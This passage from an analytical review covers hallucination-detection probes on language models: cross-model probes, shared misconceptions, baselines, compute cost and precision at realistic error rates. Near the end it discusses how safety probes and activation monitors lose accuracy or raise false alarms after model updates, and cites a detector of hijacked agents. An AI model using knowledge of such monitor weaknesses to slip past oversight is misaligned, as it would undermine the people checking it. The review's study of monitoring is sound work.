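| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.93 | 0.082 | 0.88 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-12B, SciQ | 0.85 | 0.082 | 0.85 | 0.069 |
| Mistral-12B, TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.033 | 0.79 | 0.095 |
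| Average | 0.86 | 0.057 | 0.83 | 0.079 |

The second model helped in all 16 comparisons. On average, it more than made up for the loss from changing datasets: the transferred cross-model probe scored 0.83, while M's own probe, trained on the test dataset, scored 0.81. Tan and colleagues don't specify whether λ came from the old or the new dataset's validation data in the transfer tests. If it came from the new one, those tests were slightly easier than a real transfer.

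In the bell-curve model used earlier, if a user is willing to withhold 5% of the right answers, raising the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 would increase the share of self-consistent errors caught from about a third to about 46%.

The second model also improved detection of inconsistent errors, by an average of 0.028 on the same dataset. That is half the gain on self-consistent errors, but in standard deviations the gains are similar, at about 0.28 for inconsistent errors and 0.33 for self-consistent ones. A second model therefore seems to help with errors in general, and only slightly more with self-consistent ones.

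Some of the gain may come simply from averaging two noisy scores. Combining two probes on different layers of M would show how much.

### Which second model works best?

For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, Tan and colleagues compared four second models. The first model's own probe scored 0.825.

| Second model | Chosen λ | Second model's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
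| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The researchers recommend using a larger second model from a different family. Size seems to matter more than family, since changing family added only about 0.01 at each size. However, the comparison covers only one first model and one dataset, and has no error margins. Still, Llama-3.2-3B did at least as well as the second model as Qwen2.5-14B, which is almost five times as large and reached 0.840 in the main experiment.

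With the two largest models, adding the first model's hidden states improved the AUROC by only 0.005 for Llama-3.1-70B and not at all for Qwen2.5-72B, where the best λ was 1.

The simplest explanation is that a 70-billion-parameter model often encodes the correct answer. After it processes the question about Australia, its hidden states may already favour "Canberra", so "Sydney" would leave a trace of the mismatch. This detector is useful, but it works as a fact-check by a model that encodes more facts, and its success isn't evidence that the first model's hidden states contained a sign of the error.

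Llama-3.1-70B had another possible advantage because it also graded the answers. If its own beliefs sometimes caused grading mistakes, a probe on its hidden states could learn to predict them. This can't explain much of the result, since Llama had the reference answers when grading, and Qwen2.5-72B, which didn't grade the answers, did almost as well.

### What does the 3B result imply?

Probes on the 3B models came within about 0.01 of the first model's own. Superior knowledge is a less natural explanation for this result, because 3B models generally know fewer facts than a 7B model. It may mean that much of what the first model's probe detects could be found in any model that reads the same question and answer, not only in the model that made the error. Tan and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and there are other ways to read the result.

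A 3B model may know the answer to some of these questions. The wrong answers in the test come from questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, so the larger model's general advantage in knowledge doesn't apply to them.

Similar AUROCs can also come from different information. If the scores of the Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B probes were independent among right answers and among wrong ones, the bell-curve model would predict a combined AUROC of about 0.90. Under that model, the actual value of 0.845 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the two scores. Replacing Llama-3.2-3B with Qwen2.5-3B gives a correlation of about 0.75. So the probes appear to share much but not all of their information, and to share more when their models come from the same family. A third possibility is that Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states contain a stronger private signal that its probe failed to use.

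If the shared information is mostly about which questions are hard, neither probe is detecting the error itself. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Masked by Consensus*. They used the hidden state at the end of a question, taken from either the model itself or another model, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. On full test sets, hidden states from the best other model generally worked about as well as the model's own. Named entities and nouns alone accounted for much of the performance on factual questions, which suggests that the probes partly detect familiar subjects.

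Two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe can succeed by detecting whether a question is easy for the *other* model. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. On these, the model's own hidden states had a small advantage for factual questions, typically an AUROC gain of 0.015 to 0.035 averaged over layers. They found no advantage in mathematics.

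So some of the signal seems to be private, but not much. The test doesn't carry over directly to Tan's probe, because the second model in Tan's experiment also reads the answer. Disagreement between the models hurts a probe that has only the question, because the question looks easy when the model reading it can answer it correctly. A probe that also has the answer can use that same ability to flag a wrong one.

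Tan's data could help distinguish these explanations. V would answer each question itself, and the researchers would then group M's errors by whether V is right, gives the same wrong answer or gives a different wrong answer. If V's probe works only when V is right, it is mainly using V's knowledge. If it also works when V gives the same wrong answer, it must be using something else, such as the difficulty of the question.

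### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No one appears to have published a direct replication on self-consistent errors. The closest follow-up, *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026), used a second model to find the token where a hallucination begins. It measured performance as the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing gets a score equal to only the share of tokens that begin a hallucination.

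When Gemma 2 2B read answers by the slightly smaller SmolLM2 1.7B, it scored 0.471, while the detectors on SmolLM2's own hidden states reached at most 0.38. Random guessing would score 0.024.

Gupta and Buscaldi also tried the reverse, with SmolLM2 reading answers by the much larger Mistral-7B. The best detector on SmolLM2's hidden states scored 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best on Mistral's own and 0.005 for random guessing. But the test contained only 57 such tokens and used one random seed, and the two simplest classifiers did better with Mistral's own hidden states. Gupta and Buscaldi call the evidence preliminary. It is consistent with Tan's 3B result, but it concerns hallucinations of every kind. The Mistral answers also came from RAGTruth, where the model works from supplied documents, so detecting an unsupported claim probably depends less on what the second model has memorised.

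There is also some evidence that models are especially poor judges of their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) asked models to check wrong answers to medical questions about images, without telling them which model had written each one. The models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

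### When both models share a misconception

A second model helps much less if it has learned the same false fact. Suppose a cross-model probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on errors the second model doesn't share and 0.60 on those it does. Its overall AUROC is 0.87 if 10% of the errors are shared and 0.78 if 40% are.

The 9.6% overlap reported earlier between Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B is encouraging, but other pairs may share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more often when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. This supports choosing a second model from another family. It also means a larger second model has a drawback, because the errors it makes are more likely to match the first model's. The benefit of a second model could shrink as models improve.

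Different models' errors can overlap heavily in some subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the overlap because they offer only a few wrong options.

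*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers on GPQA. All four models tested were wrong on 6 of 46 questions. The analysis was exploratory, and flawed questions could explain some of these cases.

A second model probably helps least with popular misconceptions, because models trained on similar web text are likely to absorb the same myths. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on TruthfulQA persisted when the prompt changed, which it attributes to the dataset's focus on widespread myths. Tan's results on SciQ and TriviaQA may overstate how much a second model helps with such errors, since neither dataset was designed to test for them.

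### Could the two models just compare answers?

The second model could also answer the question itself, and a disagreement between the two answers would count as a warning. This method needs no hidden states, labelled errors or trained probe.

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared sampled answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their uncertainty score is one minus the average similarity between the first model's answers and those of the whole group. If similarity is 1 when two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise, a model that always answers "Sydney" scores 0 when compared only with itself, and 0.8 when compared with a second model that answers "Canberra" eight times out of ten.

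With the same total of ten samples, comparing answers across models beat sampling from one model on average on all ten main tasks. Even among the 5% of answers that varied least within a model, different models disagreed more on wrong answers than on right ones. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70. As Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge, models with similar training data may agree on a false answer, which is also a weakness of Tan's method.

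A version that takes less compute uses the second model's token probabilities. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have the second model read the answer and calculate the perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. If it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.02, the perplexity is 50. The pass that produces the hidden states for Tan's method also produces these probabilities.

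On pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than five percentage points, they got these average AUROCs:

| Method | MMLU (multiple choice) | TriviaQA | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's perplexity | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Asking the second model whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Comparing one answer from each model | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

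Comparing single answers did best on all three, and asking the second model directly was close to guessing on two of them. In one extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions with supporting text. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the perplexity score had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana attribute this result to shared gaps in knowledge.

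These results cover all errors, so they can't be compared directly with Tan's. But they show that perplexity and a single second answer are serious baselines. Tan and colleagues don't report either, so it isn't clear how much a trained probe on the second model adds beyond checking what that model would have answered.

### What does a second model cost?

Tan and colleagues argue that their method is more efficient than earlier ways of comparing models, which need 10 to 20 additional generations per question. Whether it saves computation depends on the size of the second model. Assume that a 7B model answers a 30-token question in 10 tokens, and that computation is proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters:

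| Check | Extra computation, relative to the original answer | Memory for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| A 3B model reads the answer | 0.4 times | 6 GB |
| A 14B model reads the answer | 2 times | 28 GB |
| A 70B model reads the answer | 10 times | 140 GB |
| The first model generates ten more samples | 2.5 times | None |

A single pass through a 70B model therefore takes about four times as much computation as ten more samples. It may still be faster, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but has to generate them one at a time. For an answer this short, having the second model write its own answer as well would add little computation.

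A developer can reduce the work by setting λ to 1 and dropping the first model's probe. *Grounding Probes* uses this design, which also works with closed commercial models whose hidden states are unavailable. Tan's definition of a self-consistent error requires only sampled answers, so a developer could collect training examples from these models too.

Using a second model might also solve part of the problem of moving a probe to a new model. If the developer replaces the first model and keeps the second, the probe still receives the second model's hidden states. Tan and colleagues already have the data to check how well this works, by training a probe on Qwen2.5-14B's hidden states for Llama's self-consistent errors and testing it on those for Mistral's errors.

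## How useful is such a probe at real error rates?

Tan and colleagues tested their probes on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. In ordinary use, high-certainty errors are usually much rarer, so most of the answers a probe flags may be correct even if its AUROC is good.

### From a test score to a number of false alarms

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are high-certainty errors, and assume for now that the other 9,800 are right. A probe that catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the right answers would find 140 errors and raise 980 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, would be 140/1,120, or 12.5%. On a balanced test set of 200 errors and 200 right answers, the same probe would find 140 errors and raise only 20 false alarms, a precision of 87.5%.

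The odds that a flagged answer is wrong are

(errors / right answers) × (share of errors flagged / share of right answers flagged)

In the example this is 1/49 × 7, or one correctly flagged error for every seven false alarms. The first factor depends on the model and the questions, and a balanced test set fixes it at 1. AUROC doesn't depend on this factor, so its value is the same on a balanced test set as in the example. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, still uses AUROC as its primary metric. The CM-Score doesn't count false alarms. Accuracy is no better a guide, because the probe in the example classifies 89.6% of the 10,000 answers correctly, while a detector that never flags anything would classify about 98% correctly.

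A probe with these rates has an AUROC of about 0.90 in the bell-curve model used earlier. Tan's probes averaged 0.81 on self-consistent errors. The table shows how each would perform on the same 10,000 answers as the threshold gets stricter.

| Right answers flagged | False alarms | Errors caught, AUROC 0.90 | Precision | Errors caught, AUROC 0.81 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 140 | 12.5% | 97 | 9% |
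| 5% | 490 | 113 | 19% | 69 | 12% |
| 1% | 98 | 60 | 38% | 28 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 20 | 67% | 6 | 40% |

With a stricter threshold, each flag is more likely to be correct, but the probe misses most of the errors. The last row is the least reliable because it depends on the extreme end of the bell curve, where real scores may be quite different.

Whether 12.5% precision is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged answers. A person who checks them finds one error in every eight, compared with one in 50 when checking at random. That is worth doing if preventing one error justifies the work of eight checks. A system that automatically withholds flagged answers blocks seven correct ones for each error it stops, which many users wouldn't accept.

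Detectors in neighbouring fields have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

The 2% in these examples is illustrative. By Huang's counts, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B made high-probability errors on about 9% of questions, while Simhi's figures imply CM errors on less than 1% of the TriviaQA questions a model can answer. The probe that catches 70% and wrongly flags 10% would have a precision of about 41% at the first rate and under 7% at the second. Overall error rates vary even more. In *HalluScan* (2026), small models got 93% of TruthfulQA questions wrong but only 2.5% of those in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice set. A developer therefore has to measure the error rate on the intended questions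 before judging whether a probe is worth using.

### Sampling first, then the probe

A developer could use each method for the errors it suits. The system would draw, say, ten samples for each question. If they disagree, it would withhold the answer or send it to a person. If they all agree, it would use the specialised probe to decide whether to give the answer.

Uncertain errors may be better left to simpler methods. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the model's output confidence detected TriviaQA errors of every kind better than linear probes did, by up to 0.157 in AUROC, for every model with more than 410 million parameters.

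Suppose the samples disagree on 2,000 of the 10,000 answers, and 800 of those are wrong. The probe runs on the 8,000 unanimous answers, including the 200 high-certainty errors. If it still catches 70% of errors and flags 10% of right answers, it finds 140 errors and raises 780 false alarms. Its precision is 15%, hardly more than before, because most right answers are unanimous too. Sampling helps mainly by catching the other 800 errors. Together, the two stages stop 940 of the 1,000 errors but also withhold 22% of the right answers.

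The developer has to set the probe's threshold on unanimous answers, since those are the only ones the probe will judge. Suppose the developer instead picks a threshold that flags 10% of all 9,000 right answers, or 900. If the probe partly detects uncertainty, these might include 480 of the 1,200 right answers whose samples disagree, but only 420 of the 7,800 unanimous ones. In the two-stage system, the probe would then flag 5.4% of unanimous right answers instead of 10%, and catch fewer errors than planned. A specialised probe could also flag more than 10%, if it has learned to treat high certainty as a sign of error.

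The number of samples, the temperature and the kind of question should also match those in use. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests were tested on an independent set and flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

The probe's false-alarm rate is fairly easy to estimate because unanimous right answers are plentiful. Estimating what share of errors it catches takes more work. If 2.5% of unanimous answers are wrong, as in the example, someone has to grade about 4,000 of them to find 100 errors.

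Sampling also removes one of the probe's main advantages, its low cost. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studied systems that sample from a small model to decide when to call a larger one. These systems generate all the samples for every question, even when they keep the small model's answer. With k samples per question and a share r of questions passed on, this is cheaper than always calling the larger model only if one of the larger model's answers costs more than k/(1 − r) times as much as one of the small model's. For ten samples and 10% of questions passed on, that is about 11 times as much.

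### Routing financial answers to human reviewers

*Confidently Wrong*, the financial study described earlier, tested how a probe would perform in a review process. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered about 6,100 FinQA questions, which required finding figures in an excerpt from a company filing and using them to calculate something, such as a percentage change. The study used an ordinary correctness probe, a logistic regression on hidden states two-thirds of the way through the layers, averaged over the answer's tokens.

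Unanimous errors were far more common here than in the opening example. The table shows what share of them reviewers would catch by checking the most suspicious 20% of answers. Checking 20% of answers at random would catch about 20% of them.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous errors as a share of all answers | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| Caught by P(True) | 23% | 7% | 22% |
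| Caught by P(True) and token probabilities combined | 25% | 11% | 22% |
| Caught by a probe read before the answer | 38% | 30% | 34% |
| Caught by the probe on the answer | 40% | 26% | 33% |

For Llama, the output scores did worse than random because they selected answers that looked uncertain for review. The probes did better, but the 26% for Llama may be no better than random. The test half of the data contained roughly 165 of Llama's unanimous errors, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. As in the study's other results, the probe read before the answer did about as well as the one read after it.

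The probe on the answer caught 45% of errors of all kinds for Qwen, 38% for Llama and 44% for Gemma, compared with 37%, 36% and 32% for P(True). It was 6 to 7 percentage points ahead of the combined output scores for Qwen and Gemma and level with them for Llama.

The probe's precision depends on how often the model is wrong, and 23% of Qwen's unanimous answers were wrong. Among the 5% of these answers that the probe rated most suspicious, 79% were wrong, and these made up 17% of the unanimous errors. Checking the top 30% caught 60% of the errors with a precision of 45%. If only 2% of the unanimous answers had been wrong, and the probe had separated right from wrong equally well, its precision would have been about 20% at the first cutoff and 5% at the second.

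The study also tested a variant of the two-stage policy described above. It used part of the review budget on the answers with the worst output scores and the rest on those the probe rated most suspicious, without drawing any samples. At a 20% budget, this caught only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points more errors than the probe alone, and all three gains were compatible with zero. For Llama, it caught 16% of the unanimous errors, compared with 26% for the probe alone, because 80% of the budget went to answers with poor output scores. When reviewers' time is limited, checking those answers leaves less time for the ones the probe flags, so a developer who cares most about confident errors would need to reserve part of the budget for unanimous answers.

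### Unanimous errors in retrieval systems

*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) measured how often sampling fails in systems that answer from retrieved documents. The results show that these systems need another detector, but the study didn't test a probe.

One example question is which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the system retrieved material about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and gave his name in all five samples. Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model keeps receiving the same wrong material.

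The experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on six sets of medical and general questions, with five samples per question at temperature 1. One version of the system retrieved passages by their similarity to the question, and the other mainly followed links between named entities in a graph. The samples showed no disagreement on 59% of the first version's 280 errors and 42% of the second version's 339. A detector that relies only on disagreement could therefore catch at most 41% of the first version's errors and 58% of the second's. On one of the question sets, 79% of the first version's errors showed no disagreement with five samples, and 68% still showed none with 20.

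In the graph version, unanimous errors made up 141 of 1,117 answers, or about 13%. At that rate, a probe that caught 70% of them and flagged 10% of everything else would have a precision of about 50%. It isn't clear that a probe could do this well here, though, because a model that faithfully repeats the wrong document may process the answer much as it would a correct one. The near-chance scores on RAGTruth in *PARALLAX* also suggest that a probe might do worse.

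Julka's system instead accepted an answer only if its samples varied less than usual for that question set, the retrieved passages didn't contradict it, and the retrieved graph connected it to the question. It accepted only 86 of 1,117 answers. Of those, 91.9% were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. But more than half of the 86 came from a clinical question set that Julka had used to tune the graph check, and about 95% of all answers on that set were right. On the other sets, 31 of the 38 accepted answers were right.

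### Access, upkeep and newer models

A probe needs hidden states, which companies generally don't provide to customers who use a model over the internet. OpenAI doesn't provide them for GPT-4o-mini, so Julka couldn't have added an ordinary probe to that experiment. A customer can have an open model read the answers instead, at the extra cost described in the previous section. The company that runs a closed model can probe it directly, as Kramár and colleagues did when they built misuse probes for Gemini.

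A probe may need repair after its model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for harmful prompts, private information and two other safety targets on models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. In a follow-up test, realigning the hidden states repaired all 111 damaged cases without new labels.

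After a model update, a probe can still rank inputs about as well as before but raise many more false alarms at the same threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes for harmful prompts to flag 1% of harmless ones, then tested them after 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests. In the worst case it rose to 15%, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. A rise to 15% would turn the roughly 100 false alarms in the opening example into almost 1,500.

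Shire and Kim could reset the threshold without new labels, because a harmless prompt is still harmless after the model changes. To reset the threshold of a hallucination probe, the developer needs newly graded answers, because the updated model may answer differently. A program can grade answers to questions that have reference answers, but people have to check answers to users' own questions.

The effect of a model update on a hallucination probe is also hard to predict. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) found that fine-tuning a small number of weights made linear probes better at detecting hallucinations on TriviaQA and worse on Natural Questions, while on SQuAD the effect varied by model.

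No published study appears to have tested a hallucination probe, specialised or ordinary, on the strongest commercial models of 2026. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) tested 25 models, but the largest had 70 billion parameters. Even if probes rank the answers of stronger models just as well, their precision may be lower because there are fewer errors to find. If high-certainty errors fell from 2% of answers to 0.5%, the probe in the opening example would raise about 28 false alarms for each error it caught, instead of seven.
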